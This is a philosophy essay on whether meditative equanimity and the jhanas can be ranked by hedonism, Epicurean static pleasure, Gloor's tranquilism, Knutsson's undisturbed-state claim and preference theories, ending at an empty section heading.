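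The fourth jhana is harder for both theories. On a felt-quality theory, a neutral feeling adds nothing to welfare. An attitude theorist would have to find some liking in a person who is supposed to be neither for nor against anything. But a meditator might like the stillness without craving it. Framarin and Harris describe a similar distinction drawn by the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, between desires that arise from ignorance and motivations, such as the Buddha's compassion, that involve no error. The fourth jhana would then be a pleasure on the attitude theory, as long as the meditator likes how the stillness feels and isn't just pleased to have attained it.

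### Why rank a state higher after the pleasure has faded?

Practitioners rank the later jhanas above the earlier ones, even though by their own description the pleasure has faded. This is a problem for hedonism because the following three claims can't all be true:

- Only pleasure makes a moment good for the person who has it.
- The second jhana is far more pleasant than the fourth.
- The fourth jhana is better for the person than the second, while it lasts.

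A hedonist who maintains that these states are good because they feel pleasant has to say that the fourth jhana is worse than the second, that it contains a subtler pleasure, or that meditators rank it highly for its later benefits.

Saying that the fourth jhana is worse means overruling the people who have experienced both. Tännsjö gives reasons why a hedonist might do that. Experienced judges can disagree, two people who report on "the same" state may have had different experiences, and their preferences may reflect something other than how pleasant the states were. Since the evidence for the ranking is weak, it isn't outrageous for a hedonist to reject it. A more uncomfortable case for the hedonist is a meditator who agrees that the joy felt much better but still thinks the fourth jhana was the better state to be in. Because they agree about how the states felt, the hedonist has to tell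 her that she is wrong about what is good for her.

Hedonists could call the later states subtler pleasures, but this can easily make hedonism empty. Van der Deijl considers the view that a pleasure is any experience that is valuable to have. On that definition, every good experience would automatically count as a pleasure, so none could be a counterexample to hedonism.

Under this definition, we also cannot describe some ordinary trade-offs. Someone who watches a bleak Ingmar Bergman film about a failing marriage instead of a feel-good comedy seems to give up some pleasure for something beautiful and moving. If every valuable experience is a pleasure, she has only swapped one pleasure for another. We would have to say the same of a meditator who lets go of bliss for equanimity, although the traditional accounts describe this step as giving up pleasure.

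Van der Deijl traces the mistake to an ambiguity in attitude theories. These theories can require that a person like how an experience *feels*, or only that the person like the experience as a whole. Someone might like watching the Bergman film as a whole, for its artistry, while finding every feeling it produces miserable. Only the first requirement keeps "pleasure" from covering everything that people value in experience.

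Labukt's view that there are several kinds of pleasant feeling carries a similar risk. Hidalgo, drawing on Labukt, says these kinds are united by all being good because of how they feel. This criterion is narrower than counting any valuable experience, but it doesn't help classify the fourth jhana, because we are trying to find out whether that state is good because of how it feels.

If meditators rated the fourth jhana as very pleasant when asked right after it, and could distinguish how pleasant it was from how valuable they thought it was, the hedonist would have evidence of subtle pleasure. Their use of words like "happiness" is not enough to show this. Crisp claimed that a reader could find *Pride and Prejudice* more enjoyable than any amount of time drinking lemonade. Heathwood thinks that if she said so, we should charitably take her to mean that the novel was better or more important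 to her. It seems right to interpret a meditator who says that no amount of joy could match the happiness of equanimity in the same way.

A more promising version of the reply is that joy may come with agitation, so a state with less joy could still have a higher hedonic level overall. Suppose the joy in the second jhana adds 8 and the agitation subtracts 3, for a total of 5. Removing only the agitation raises the total to 8, but removing both lowers it to 0. The fourth jhana, which lacks both, therefore has a higher level than the second only if something else pleasant remains, or if nothing can feel better than being undisturbed, an Epicurean claim that Knutsson discusses. Tännsjö would object to adding up the parts of a moment in this way, since he thinks we feel only the whole. If he is right, we still need the meditator's own rating of the whole moment.

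Valuing the later states for their effects fits best with the texts' emphasis on how pleasure leads to craving and craving to suffering. But Framarin and Harris point out that the Buddha exempts the pleasure of meditation from this warning, saying that it doesn't stimulate harmful craving. If he is right, avoiding craving can't be the reason to prefer equanimity to jhanic joy, and the later states must have some other benefit, perhaps steadier attention or less irritability the next day. Whether the fourth jhana provides more of that benefit than the second is a factual question that the brain studies did not address.

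We could test this reply by imagining a meditator who has one hour to live, expects no rebirth, and could spend the hour in either joy or equanimity. If she values equanimity only for its effects, she should choose joy, so if she still chooses equanimity, its effects don't explain her ranking. The question is hard to ask of a traditional Buddhist, who may believe that the last moments of this life affect the next, but a secular practitioner could answer it.

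### Whether Abhidharma implies hedonism

If Hidalgo's argument works, then a Buddhist who accepts the Abhidharma picture of reality has to side with the hedonist here. It goes as follows:

1. The only things that ultimately exist are *dharmas*.
2. Something can be intrinsically good only if it ultimately exists.
3. So anything intrinsically good must be a dharma.
4. The only dharmas that could plausibly be intrinsically good are pleasures.
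5. So only pleasures are intrinsically good.

A dharma is a simple property at one place and time, such as the redness of this patch. A pitcher is not a dharma, because we can break it down into parts. Hidalgo counts pleasant feeling as a dharma because we can't break it down any further. He takes the first premise from Abhidharma without arguing for it, so anyone who thinks pitchers and people are as real as patches of colour need not accept his conclusion.

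The second premise is more surprising, since most things we care about are composite. Hidalgo's defence starts from the Buddhist distinction between ultimate and conventional truth. "My car exists" is conventionally true but not ultimately true. Hidalgo takes a claim to be conventionally true when talking that way reliably leads to successful practice. If I tell the mechanic that my car's engine light is on, the car gets fixed. By contrast, people who blame disease on evil spirits waste effort on rituals instead of putting it into vaccines.

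Hidalgo then defines a successful practice as one that promotes wellbeing. Defining wellbeing with conventional truths would therefore be circular, because we would need to know what wellbeing is before we could tell which statements were conventionally true. He concludes that the truth about what is good must be an ultimate truth.

But the circularity comes from his definition of success. Suppose instead that a practice succeeds when it achieves what people were trying to do. The car example still works, because I wanted the car to run and now it runs, and it doesn't presuppose a theory of welfare. A defender of Abhidharma might have reasons to reject this definition, but Hidalgo would need to give them.

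The premise also seems to rule out too much, because welfare is what is good *for someone*, and persons are composites. Hidalgo defines hedonism by comparing two beings with the same pleasures and pains over their lives, yet neither a being nor a life is a dharma. He could answer that the pleasures are what is ultimately good, and that talk about whose life they belong to is useful shorthand. But if he allows shorthand for persons, it is hard to see why someone who values friendship can't use it too.

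Hidalgo defends the fourth premise by elimination. He considers mental factors that occur in every experience according to Abhidharma, such as attention, perception and volition, and concludes that none of them is good for its own sake. Volition, for instance, coordinates the mind in pursuit of a goal, so its value depends on the goal. This is fairly convincing for the factors he discusses, but they are the least likely to be good for their own sake, because they occur in bad experiences as well as good ones.

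The factors that Abhidharma calls wholesome, including compassion, non-greed and non-delusion, are better candidates. Hidalgo replies that Buddhist writers didn't clearly distinguish intrinsic from instrumental value, so we can't tell from the label which kind they meant. He gives the example of fear of wrongdoing, which is wholesome but seems useful only because it keeps people from doing harm. This is a good reason not to infer intrinsic value from the label, but the factors may still have it. Fear of wrongdoing is also an unusually easy case, since many people would be much more reluctant to say that compassion is good only for its effects.

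One of Hidalgo's thought experiments seems to weaken his fourth premise. An evildoer implants a device that makes your feelings permanently flat, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, while you go on working and looking after your children. Almost everyone would agree that the device is terrible for you, and Hidalgo uses this to show that pleasure is good. But according to the tradition, a meditator in the fourth jhana also feels flat. If she is better off at that moment than the device's victim, something other than pleasant feeling must explain the difference. A hedonist can deny that she is better off or insist that her state is slightly pleasant, but both replies have the problems described above.

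Hidalgo also can't use an attitude theory to find the missing pleasure, because a feeling together with someone's liking for it is a composite and so fails his second premise. This commits him to a felt-quality theory, and he must then answer the heterogeneity objection that pleasures share no common quality. His answer borrows from a school of Abhidharma that denied the existence of universals. If no two things ever literally share a quality, pleasures don't need to share one, and we may group them under one word because it is useful to do so. This answers the objection, but if feelings count as pleasures only because it is useful to group them that way, there may be no deeper fact about whether the feeling of the fourth jhana is a pleasure.

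### The Buddha and the king

In Majjhima Nikaya 14, the Buddha claims to experience more pleasure than King Bimbisara of Magadha. This is probably the best textual evidence that early Buddhists valued pleasure, since someone who thought pleasure worthless would have little reason to boast of having more of it.

But other Buddhist texts are scathing about pleasure. The poet Śāntideva compared sensual desires to "honey on a razor's edge". Framarin and Harris describe two ways a hedonist could make sense of both attitudes. The first is that only some pleasures, such as those of meditation and generosity, are intrinsically good. The second is that all pleasures are intrinsically good, but most sensual ones do more harm than good by feeding craving.

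Hedonists who object to sensual pleasures only because of their consequences have a more convincing form of hedonism than those who deny that these pleasures count as good at all. The second group has to explain what is wrong with the pleasures themselves. If the explanation is that they are ignoble or rest on a delusion, then nobility or understanding seems to matter as well as pleasure. The first group doesn't have this problem, because they object to sensual pleasures for the same reason ordinary hedonists object to heroin.

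Neither reading helps with equanimity. According to Framarin and Harris, the pleasure in the Buddha's boast consists of *sukha* and *pīti*, the pleasure and joy of the early jhanas, which are both absent by the fourth. The discourse is therefore evidence that meditative bliss is better than royal luxury, which few hedonists would dispute, but not evidence of how the Buddha would have ranked bliss against calm. The claim that one person has more pleasure than another also doesn't imply that pleasure is all that matters to how well off they are.

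### Other ways for an experience to be good

Critics of hedonism have long called it a "philosophy of swine", because it seems to imply that a pig with enough simple pleasures could live better than a human. In Fred Feldman's modern version of this objection, a character called Porky spends all his time having sex with pigs and enjoys it enormously. If only the amount of pleasure counts, Porky may be better off than most of us.

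Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the people to ask are those who know both higher and lower pleasures. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Scholars disagree about how much better he took the higher pleasures to be (van der Deijl 2016, *What happiness science can learn from John Stuart Mill*). On one reading, no quantity of lower pleasure could make up for losing a higher one. On the other, higher pleasures are just much more pleasurable, and only people who have tried both can find this out.

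Meditators fit the second reading fairly well. They have all known ordinary pleasures, while most of their critics have never been in jhana. Mill also distinguished happiness from contentment, and thought a satisfied person might be less happy than a dissatisfied one who has known better things. That is a reason to distrust the contentment of someone with very limited experience, but not that of a meditator who chose contentment after trying the alternatives.

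Still, Mill's distinction probably means he isn't a hedonist. G. E. Moore argued that if two pleasures are equally pleasant and one is better because of its quality, then something besides pleasure is good. Tännsjö agrees, and adds that whole experiences are hard to sort into higher and lower. He describes a night at the opera where he enjoys the music, finds one of the singers attractive and still feels the effects of a good dinner. It isn't clear whether this is a high pleasure or a low one. Jhana might be easier to sort, since it has fewer parts, but a hedonist couldn't prefer it for its quality alone.

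Van der Deijl applies Moore's point to more recent attempts to rescue hedonism. Ben Bramble holds that a pleasure adds to lifetime wellbeing only if it brings something new, so Porky, whose pleasures are all alike, gains little from them. Van der Deijl objects that nothing about pleasure itself explains why repeated pleasures should stop counting. Bramble's view also implies that somebody who has entered the second jhana thousands of times would gain nothing from entering it again, however blissful it was, unless it felt different in some way.

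According to his own theory, pluralistic experientialism, a person's welfare depends only on their balance of pleasure over pain until it reaches a certain level. Above that level, goods such as novelty, compassion and self-understanding also count, and they count for more the better the person's life already is. Porky's welfare reaches that level but does not rise above it.

Equanimity does not fit easily into such a theory, because Van der Deijl lets the additional goods improve an experience only if it contains at least some pleasure. If the fourth jhana is strictly neutral, adding equanimity to his list would not change the jhana's score. He includes the condition because of Antti Kauppinen's objection that a new experience you don't enjoy at all may not benefit you. To drop the condition for equanimity, one would have to show that it is good for people even when they get no pleasure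 from it.

Daniel Haybron's account of happiness provides a different kind of support. He identifies happiness with a person's overall emotional condition, which includes inner calm as well as engagement with life and feelings such as joy. A calm person can therefore be happy in one important respect without many intense pleasures. The account fits the lasting serenity some people get from practice much better than it fits half an hour in absorption, because Haybron is more interested in moods and emotional tendencies than in passing episodes. A hedonist can reply that someone with a settled inner calm usually finds life more pleasant. And Haybron's account of what happiness is doesn't by itself show that every part of happiness is good for its own sake.

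### Whether equanimity belongs on the list

Equanimity is a separate good only if it makes a moment better even when the amount of pleasure stays the same. To test this, we can compare a meditator in the fourth jhana with the victim of Hidalgo's device, assuming both have perfectly neutral feelings and neither state has later effects. Many people would rather be the meditator. But it is difficult to imagine her calm without imagining that it feels nice, and difficult to imagine the victim without some sense of loss, so their preference may be based on a difference in pleasure.

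Meditators who have been in the state could judge this better than the rest of us. Researchers could ask them to rate each jhana immediately afterwards, once for how pleasant it was and once for how good it was to be in, leaving aside its usefulness. If the fourth jhana scored high on both, the hedonist's appeal to subtle pleasure would look right. If it scored near neutral on pleasantness but high on goodness, there would be a real case for including equanimity on the list of welfare goods, especially if meditators who had never learned the traditional ranking of the jhanas gave the same answers.

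For now, the evidence that equanimity is a separate good consists mostly of rankings by people whose teachers had already taught them how the states rank. That makes equanimity a candidate but doesn't refute hedonism. The case for equanimity towards pain is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to find value in a neutral feeling. If a person with a toothache minds it less, she is better off according to attitude theories of pleasure. Felt-quality theorists can agree if she also feels less of the distress that usually comes with the pain.

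## Choosing the zero and the top of the scale

Someone who stops minding her toothache is better off than she was a minute ago, but she may only have got back to the point where nothing is wrong. Most people assume that a moment can go better than that, and that bliss is an example. Epicurus and several modern writers think instead that the best a moment can be is free of trouble, so they put the top of the scale where most of us would put the middle.

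### Why the zero matters

The zero matters when we compare experiences of different lengths, because each additional moment raises the total if it scores above zero and lowers it if it scores below. We can compare experiences of equal length without a zero. If bliss scores 8 points more than calm, it still does after we subtract 3 from every rating.

A ten-year life at level 6 has a total welfare of 60, and a twenty-year life at level 4 has a total of 80. If we raise the zero by 3 points, the levels become 3 and 1 and the totals become 30 and 20. The shorter life now has the higher total, although nobody feels any different. Raising the zero by *k* points subtracts *k* × *T* from the total for a life of length *T*, so longer lives always lose more.

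A value function also has to assign a number to dreamless sleep. Hedonists usually assign it zero, the same as a waking moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, cites Tännsjö's point that this assignment is a separate decision. The claim that pleasure is good doesn't determine the value of a time without experience.

People may also put the zero in the wrong place when they rate their own feelings. Gloor quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who suspects that many of the states we call "neutral" are slightly bad, such as mild boredom or a vague worry about the future that we are too used to to notice. If he is right, a meditator who reached a true zero would feel better than she does on an ordinary "neutral" afternoon, even without any subtle pleasure. That could explain some of the appeal of equanimity, but not why meditators rank it above intense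 joy, which should still be well above zero on a hedonist's scale.

### Epicurus and the removal of pain

Epicurus (341–270 BCE) held that happiness results from the absence of bodily pain and mental disturbance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005). He called this condition pleasure. Drawing on the classicist Phillip Mitsis, Knutsson explains that ancient sources distinguish two kinds of pleasure. Kinetic pleasures are the positive sensations people usually mean by the word, while static pleasures arise once pain or distress has gone. Epicurus considered static pleasure the greatest good, and in his *Principal Doctrines*, printed in *Epicurus Extant Remains*, he wrote that pleasure reaches its limit with "the removal of all that is painful".

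Epicurus's reason for this, in the *Letter to Menoeceus*, is that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us, so someone who isn't in pain doesn't need any more of it. This seems right about need. But people can benefit from things they didn't need, such as an unexpected visit from a friend, so the argument doesn't show that nothing could improve a painless moment.

Scholars disagree about which pleasures count as static. Konstan (2012), in *Epicurean Happiness*, classes sweet smells as kinetic pleasures, which may accompany the highest state but are unnecessary. *Pleasure and the Absence of Pain*, an Emory University dissertation, counts any painless sensation that a person notices as static, so even an everyday pleasure such as a taste is an instance of the highest pleasure. The dissertation classes drinking when thirsty as kinetic because it restores the body to its natural state.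 But according to *Epicurus' "Kinetic" and "Katastematic" Pleasures. A Reappraisal*, it would be static because it removes a pain.

On the usual reading of Epicurus, the surging joy of the early jhanas would be a kinetic pleasure and the calm of the fourth would be a static one. The meditation manuals deny that the fourth jhana is pleasant, whereas Epicurus would presumably have called it the greatest pleasure. They could still agree about how it feels, because Epicurus used "pleasure" for any state free of pain and distress.

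The Cyrenaics, a rival school of hedonists, thought that pleasure and pain both involve motion. On their view, someone who is merely free of pain has neither and is in much the same condition as a sleeper or, in a harsher version of the objection, a corpse. Modern readers have similar complaints. *Epicurus on Pleasure and the Complete Life* reports that sympathetic scholars are frustrated because Epicurus's hedonism seems too austere for anyone to thrive on. Philosophy Now's *The Pleasure Principle* sides with the Cyrenaics because a life devoted to pleasure ought to include some fun. In *Tranquility Ethics*, McGinn values tranquility highly but notes that rocks are tranquil and concedes that tranquility is partly a matter of not feeling certain things.

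Epicurus can say that a corpse isn't at the limit of pleasure, because it feels nothing and what lacks sensation "is nothing to us". EpicureanFriends, a website that promotes his philosophy, similarly argues that we don't picture someone numb when we hear "fearless", so we shouldn't when we hear "free of pain".

This is a good reply to the joke, but it creates a problem for the theory. The sleeper and the contented person are both free of pain. If the contented person is better off, something else must explain the difference, perhaps the healthy functioning that the Emory dissertation describes. That would be a positive good, and we could then ask whether someone could have more of it. The alternative, which Gloor accepts, is that the sleeper is just as well off.

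### Tranquilism

Gloor's tranquilism modernises these Epicurean and Buddhist ideas. It centres on craving, a consciously felt need to change something about one's present experience. On this view, a moment is as good as it can be for the person if and only if it contains no craving, and stronger craving makes it worse.

Cravings arise in two ways. A smoker may think of a cigarette and long for the rush, or someone may notice that her shoes pinch and want the feeling to stop. Gloor thinks both are bad because the person doesn't accept her experience as it is. He doesn't think it matters whether she gets what she craved. If someone at work is longing for the beach, an enjoyable conversation with a colleague can end the craving as well as going to the beach would.

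Preferences differ from a felt need to change how one feels now. People have preferences even while they are asleep, and someone can want a university degree after thinking about her goals without feeling any such need. Gloor counts only the felt need as bad in itself.

In support, he points to pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people report feeling pain but not being bothered by it. If we have no reason to relieve such pain for its own sake, then the bad part of ordinary pain seems to be the craving for it to end. This is a plausible account of suffering, but it gives us little help in choosing the top of the scale, because someone could accept it and still think that joy is good.

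Gloor's argument about the top of the scale is that moments of contentment are as flawless as bliss. Pleasure usually frees us from craving by filling our attention, so that we stop noticing an itch or a worry. But people absorbed in work they do well and meditators in a tranquil state are also free of craving, and many of them wouldn't call the experience intensely pleasurable. To them, nothing about these moments seems to need changing, and Gloor concludes from this that the moments are flawless.

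He doesn't offer tranquilism as a complete ethics or even as an account of a whole life. He says a life spent in nothing but video-game flow may be missing something important, but not a better experience at each moment. People's goals and achievements may also have value, and other theories can account for that value.

### One hour of each state

The hedonist rule is the sum from the oyster example, with pleasure (*p*) and suffering (*s*) scored separately and *t* again standing for duration. The tranquilist rule counts only craving (*c*):

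Hedonism: V = (p₁ − s₁) × t₁ + (p₂ − s₂) × t₂ + …

Tranquilism: V = −(c₁ × t₁) − (c₂ × t₂) − …

Gloor evaluates only single moments, so adding moments together goes further than he does. The table applies the two rules to one hour of each state, using invented numbers. An example of excited pursuit is someone bidding at an auction, thrilled and longing to win.

| One hour of | Pleasure | Suffering | Craving | Hedonism | Tranquilism |
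|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Calm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Excited pursuit | 9 | 0 | 3 | 9 | −3 |
| Dreamless sleep | none | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The hour of bliss is worth nine hours of calm according to hedonism, but only one according to tranquilism. Under tranquilism, replacing all the calm in a life with bliss would not improve that life.

The pursuit row assumes that the bidder craves something without suffering, and both sides might question that. A hedonist may think that longing always feels slightly bad, in which case suffering is above 0 and the score should be lower than 9. Gloor thinks that craving *is* suffering, so for him a hedonist has failed to record the bidder's suffering. He might also deny that the bidder is craving anything. Someone happily planning a vacation pictures something she doesn't have yet, but she already feels good and doesn't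 need her present feelings to change. If the bidder is like her, tranquilism gives the hour 0.

Both rules give dreamless sleep a 0. Hedonists have to explain why a time without any experience should get the same score as a neutral waking moment. The tranquilist result is more surprising, because sleep ties with bliss and scores higher than the auction. Gloor admits that his definition doesn't cover unconsciousness, because it concerns only experiences. He thinks the natural extension is to put unconsciousness among the best states, since there is nobody for whom anything is wrong. A tranquilist could refuse to extend the definition, but then the function couldn't compare an hour asleep with an hour awake. Whether tranquilists extend it also determines how they score cessation.

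### Whether calm people gain anything from joy

Tranquilism is one of several "minimalist" theories, which hold that welfare consists entirely in the absence of bad things. A minimalist hedonist counts only suffering, and a minimalist with an objective list might count ignorance as bad without counting knowledge as a good that could make up for pain. Antifrustrationism applies the same idea to preferences.

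The main reason to accept a minimalist theory is distrust of offsetting, the assumption that enough good things can make up for any bad thing in the same life. Suppose an hour of unbearable agony scores −100, an hour of bliss scores 9, and an hour of calm scores 1. A hedonist who adds up the scores would prefer the hour of agony plus twenty hours of bliss, which total 80, to twenty-one hours of calm, which total 21. Many people would choose the calm. Under a minimalist rule, bliss adds nothing, so it can't make up for the agony.

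However, a hedonist could reject this trade without putting the top of the scale at zero, either by counting suffering more heavily than pleasure or by holding that no amount of pleasure makes up for the worst suffering. Joy would still be good on either view when no agony is involved.

Minimalists also have to address cases where there is no suffering to prevent. Suppose everyone in a world is always calm, and someone could add an hour of joy to each person's day without any sacrifice or later effects. A tranquilist has to say that this would not improve anyone's experience, but to many people, forgoing the joy seems like a waste.

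Gloor replies that most people prefer pizza to potatoes when they think about both, but someone absorbed in eating potatoes may find nothing wrong with her meal. The comparison exists only for an observer, or for her when she steps back from the experience. This explains why the calm people wouldn't miss the joy. But hedonists usually claim that these people are worse off without it, and a person can be worse off than she might have been without noticing, just as she can be less healthy without noticing.

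Gloor has a different reply for peak experiences, such as holding one's newborn child. He suggests that they owe much of their appeal to their place in the person's life. If the memories were fake and there was no child, the experience would be substantially less attractive, even if it felt the same. That seems true, and it is a good reason not to treat all the value of such moments as hedonic. But the intense joy would remain, and the question about the calm world was whether that joy is worth anything.

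Another of Gloor's examples shows the difference most clearly. It is three in the morning and you are lying comfortably in a warm bed. If you got up and walked through the cold for a minute, you could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life, but you would forget all of it afterwards. Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay in bed, and many people would agree. Using the numbers from the table, and scoring the cold minute 3 for both suffering and craving, the trip is worth about 18 to a hedonist, compared with about 2 for staying in bed. Under the tranquilist rule, the trip scores −0.05 and staying in bed scores 0, so getting up would be a slight mistake. That is much harder to believe than the weaker claim that nobody has to get up.

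Gloor can say that a person who wants a life with a lot of pleasure has a reason to seek it, because her goals may matter as well as her experiences. Joy would then have value only because she wants it, and a calm person with no such goal would still gain nothing from it. McGinn takes a less extreme position. He thinks we value pleasure partly because it brings peace of mind, but allows that the feeling itself may also have some value. His example is a writer who needs time alone and whose friend keeps arranging delightful diversions for her. The example shows that more pleasure isn't always welcome, but not that the writer wants tranquility, because she may simply care more about her writing.

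### Whether anything feels better than being undisturbed

So far the dispute has been about value. Gloor can agree that bliss feels better than calm while denying that it *is* better. In a draft paper, Knutsson (2022) defends a claim about the feeling itself, that no experience has a higher hedonic level than a completely undisturbed one. If that is correct, even a hedonist has to put the top of the scale there, and the 9 for bliss in the table is wrong.

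The claim depends on a very demanding idea of "undisturbed". Knutsson lists over a hundred kinds of disturbance, including boredom, loneliness, effort and any feeling that something ought to be better, and an undisturbed experience must be free of all of them. He thinks that differences in disturbance can account for every difference in how good experiences feel. People who seek out music or parties, for example, may be escaping restlessness and boredom. He says he can't make sense of an experience being on the positive side of neutral.

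Knutsson quotes a counterexample that raises the obvious objection. The philosopher Tim O'Keefe imagines being warm, full and hydrated when somebody offers him a chocolate bon-bon. He enjoys it, so he seems to have more pleasure than before. Knutsson can reply that someone who is warm and full may still be bored or tense, in which case the chocolate may have made him feel less bad.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who studies introspection, suggested a version that seems to get around this reply, though he may not endorse it. In it, two experiences contain exactly the same disturbance, but one also includes the taste of a delicious dessert. The one with the dessert presumably feels better, and presumably still does once the disturbance is removed from both. Knutsson rejects even the first step. He says desserts normally make us feel better by reducing boredom or dissatisfaction, and the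 example rules that out by keeping the disturbance equal, so we shouldn't trust our expectation that the taste would still help.

A third objection depends on comparing the size of two differences. Suppose a meditator who can't detect any disturbance is at −1. If dancing feels 5 points better than the meditation, dancing must be at +4. Knutsson questions whether we can measure such differences. He adds that the undetected disturbances might be large. If the meditator was really at −6, dancing would only bring her to −1.

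People certainly can miss feelings they have grown used to, and they tend to describe their feelings as their theories lead them to expect. But if a large disturbance can always be hidden in a state that seems calm, it is hard to see what report could count against Knutsson's claim. He says he wants only to show that the claim is a reasonable contender, and he does show that the example of eating a piece of chocolate isn't enough to refute it.

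The joy of the early jhanas is harder for Knutsson to explain. If joy were only relief, we would expect it to be strongest where there was the most to relieve, but this joy surges in someone who is already fairly calm and whose attention has settled. Knutsson could reply that a deep background tension disappears at the same moment. That is possible, but it looks like an extra assumption, and it is simpler to say that the joy feels good.

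### What two meditators report

Knutsson (2023) published a conversation with Roger Thisdell, a meditation teacher whose view goes further than Knutsson's. Thisdell reports that every experience contains some disturbance, which he calls contraction, though it may be so slight that nobody would complain about it. He would score experiences on a scale that runs down from 0. Only cessation, which he doesn't regard as an experience, reaches 0. He believes his own welfare is exceptionally high, by which he means that his average is closer to 0 than most people's.

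Thisdell explains pleasure as a judgement we make after a pressure has gone. For example, someone who walks home tired and then sees a beautiful sunset feels less burdened and calls the change pleasant. Thisdell says people who practise the jhanas very commonly rank the seventh and eighth above the first. He also told Knutsson that 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic, didn't feel better than the closest he had come to being undisturbed.

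If Thisdell is right, there are no undisturbed experiences, and Knutsson's claim that nothing feels better than an undisturbed experience is true only because there are none to compare anything with. Tranquilism would be less affected, because a contraction too slight to complain about needn't involve craving, so a calm hour could still score 0.

There are reasons to be careful with this evidence. Thisdell had read Knutsson's draft before they spoke, and Knutsson often suggested the answer himself ("I guess you would say no") before Thisdell agreed. Knutsson then cites the conversation in the paper. Thisdell also says that people who have had cessations and know the jhanas tend to understand his opinion better, but that may be because of what they experienced or what they were taught.

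Training could affect the reports in either direction. Thisdell compares introspection to a sport that people get better at with practice, and he may notice feelings that the rest of us overlook. But he also says he pays a lot of attention to negative feelings, and looking for slight unpleasantness may be enough to produce it. Knutsson doubts that attention could create the substantial disturbances he finds in his own experience, which is a fair point about serious discontent but less convincing for a barely noticeable contraction.

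The second report, Stefan Torges's *Notes on equanimity from the inside* (2026), comes from someone with far less practice. Halfway through his second ten-day retreat, he felt a deep equanimity that he clearly preferred to the bliss he had felt earlier, but not because it was more positive in the same way. His back hurt, and that was somehow okay. Bliss had made him want more, but he felt no urge to spread the equanimity and no loss when it ended. He concludes that tranquilism fits the state better than hedonism does. If equanimity were just a better kind of pleasure, he argues, he should have wanted to spread it even more than he had wanted to spread bliss.

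A hedonist can reply that how good a state feels differs from how strongly it makes us want more. Some comments on *Notes on equanimity from the inside* support this. One reader, who had also been on two retreats, preferred equanimity to chasing bliss but had never felt that bliss must be spread everywhere. Another cited experiments in which researchers reduced people's desire for a drug without reducing the euphoria it gave them. So the lack of an urge for more doesn't show that equanimity falls outside the hedonist's scale.

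Torges also reports that his mind produced images of all his friends dying horribly, and that he watched them without pain. The moment may have been flawless by Gloor's definition. Someone who finds that disturbing has a reason to agree with Gloor that tranquilism can't be a complete ethics, since what happens to one's friends matters whether or not one craves anything, but it is less clear that the moment was bad for Torges.

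Meditators don't all agree about the ranking either. Thisdell says it would be interesting to find someone who had been undisturbed and thought a rock concert felt better. One of Torges's readers comes fairly close. This person spent 2025 in a state that felt very equanimous and loved it, then deliberately cultivated more energetic feelings because they also loved being driven. By their own estimate, their equanimity was probably not as deep as Torges's, and loving a state isn't the same as finding that it feels better.

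### Telling "feels better" from "feels less bad"

A rating of the whole moment can't show which of the two views is right, because someone who moves from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale may have gained a pleasure or lost a disturbance. Researchers would need to ask about joy and disturbance separately. On Knutsson's view, once they know how disturbed two people are, knowing who is more joyful shouldn't help them predict who feels better. If joy still made a difference among equally disturbed people, that would be evidence against his view, though he could reply that the questions had missed some of the disturbance.

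A better test would turn the dessert example into an experiment. Researchers could recruit meditators who are good at noticing small disturbances, wait until they report none, and then surprise half of them with a taste or a piece of music that they love. The surprise would leave them no time to start craving it. If the pleasure is only relief, it should do little for people who have almost nothing to be relieved of, and much more for people who are bored or tense. If it makes both groups feel better by a similar amount, it is probably a positive feeling. The meditation would have to be light enough for the meditators to notice the taste or music.

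Researchers could test how much doctrine influences these reports by teaching beginners the same technique with different descriptions. They would tell some to expect a subtle tension in every experience, tell others to expect a subtle delight, and tell the rest nothing in particular. If beginners found what they had been told to expect, Thisdell's report would be much weaker evidence, and so would reports of subtle pleasure in the fourth jhana. If all three groups found the tension, his claim that training reveals it would look much stronger.

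People's preferences could help us set the zero. We can ask someone whether she would rather have slept through the last hour, assuming she would have missed nothing useful and her memory of it would be the same either way. If she would rather have slept, the hour was probably below zero for her. If she is glad to have been awake for a calm hour, and gladder still for a joyful one, that suggests the scale extends above zero. But many people would find it hard to set aside what they got done in the hour.

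Results like these could refute Knutsson, whose claim is about how experiences feel, but not Gloor. Suppose the surprised meditators say that the music felt wonderful and that nothing had been bothering them beforehand. Gloor can accept both claims and still hold that they were already as well off as an experience could make them.

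## Testing preference theories against people who want little

According to preference theory, surprising a calm meditator with music benefits her only if she wants to hear it. How good the music feels doesn't matter in itself. People who want very little are therefore a difficult case for the theory, and one report suggests that a person can have little desire even for extreme bliss.

### Bliss that is easy to forget

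Nick Cammarata, a meditator who worked at OpenAI, described his experience of jhana on Twitter, and Scott Alexander discussed it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In Alexander's paraphrase, jhana is orders of magnitude better than even amazing sex, and a skilled meditator can enter it on demand with no side effects. Yet Cammarata keeps up an ordinary job and social life and often forgets that jhana is an option.

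This is odd because people usually repeat what gives them pleasure. Someone who finds a superb bakery near the office will probably go back. Alexander doubts that normal models of reward can explain why such an intense pleasure does so little to make people repeat it.

The report is one person's account, relayed secondhand, and it conflicts with that of Torges, who found that bliss made him want more. But even a few people like Cammarata would be a problem for anyone who infers welfare from choices. Suppose a meditator has a free hour every evening, and she typically spends six evenings a week watching television and one in jhana. If an hour of jhana scores 9 and an hour of television scores 2 (again, invented numbers), her weekly total is 21, but seven evenings of jhana would have given her 63. An observer who sees only her choices would conclude that television is usually better for her.

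Earlier welfare economists could avoid that conclusion. According to Heathwood's *Desire-fulfillment theory* (2015), they located value in states of mind and used desires as an indirect sign of them. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself. John Harsanyi, for example, held in 1977 that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for him. On the earlier view, the meditator's evenings are misleading evidence about her welfare. A follower of Harsanyi can say that her choices don't reflect her preferences, but must still judge her welfare by those preferences.

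### Wanting and liking

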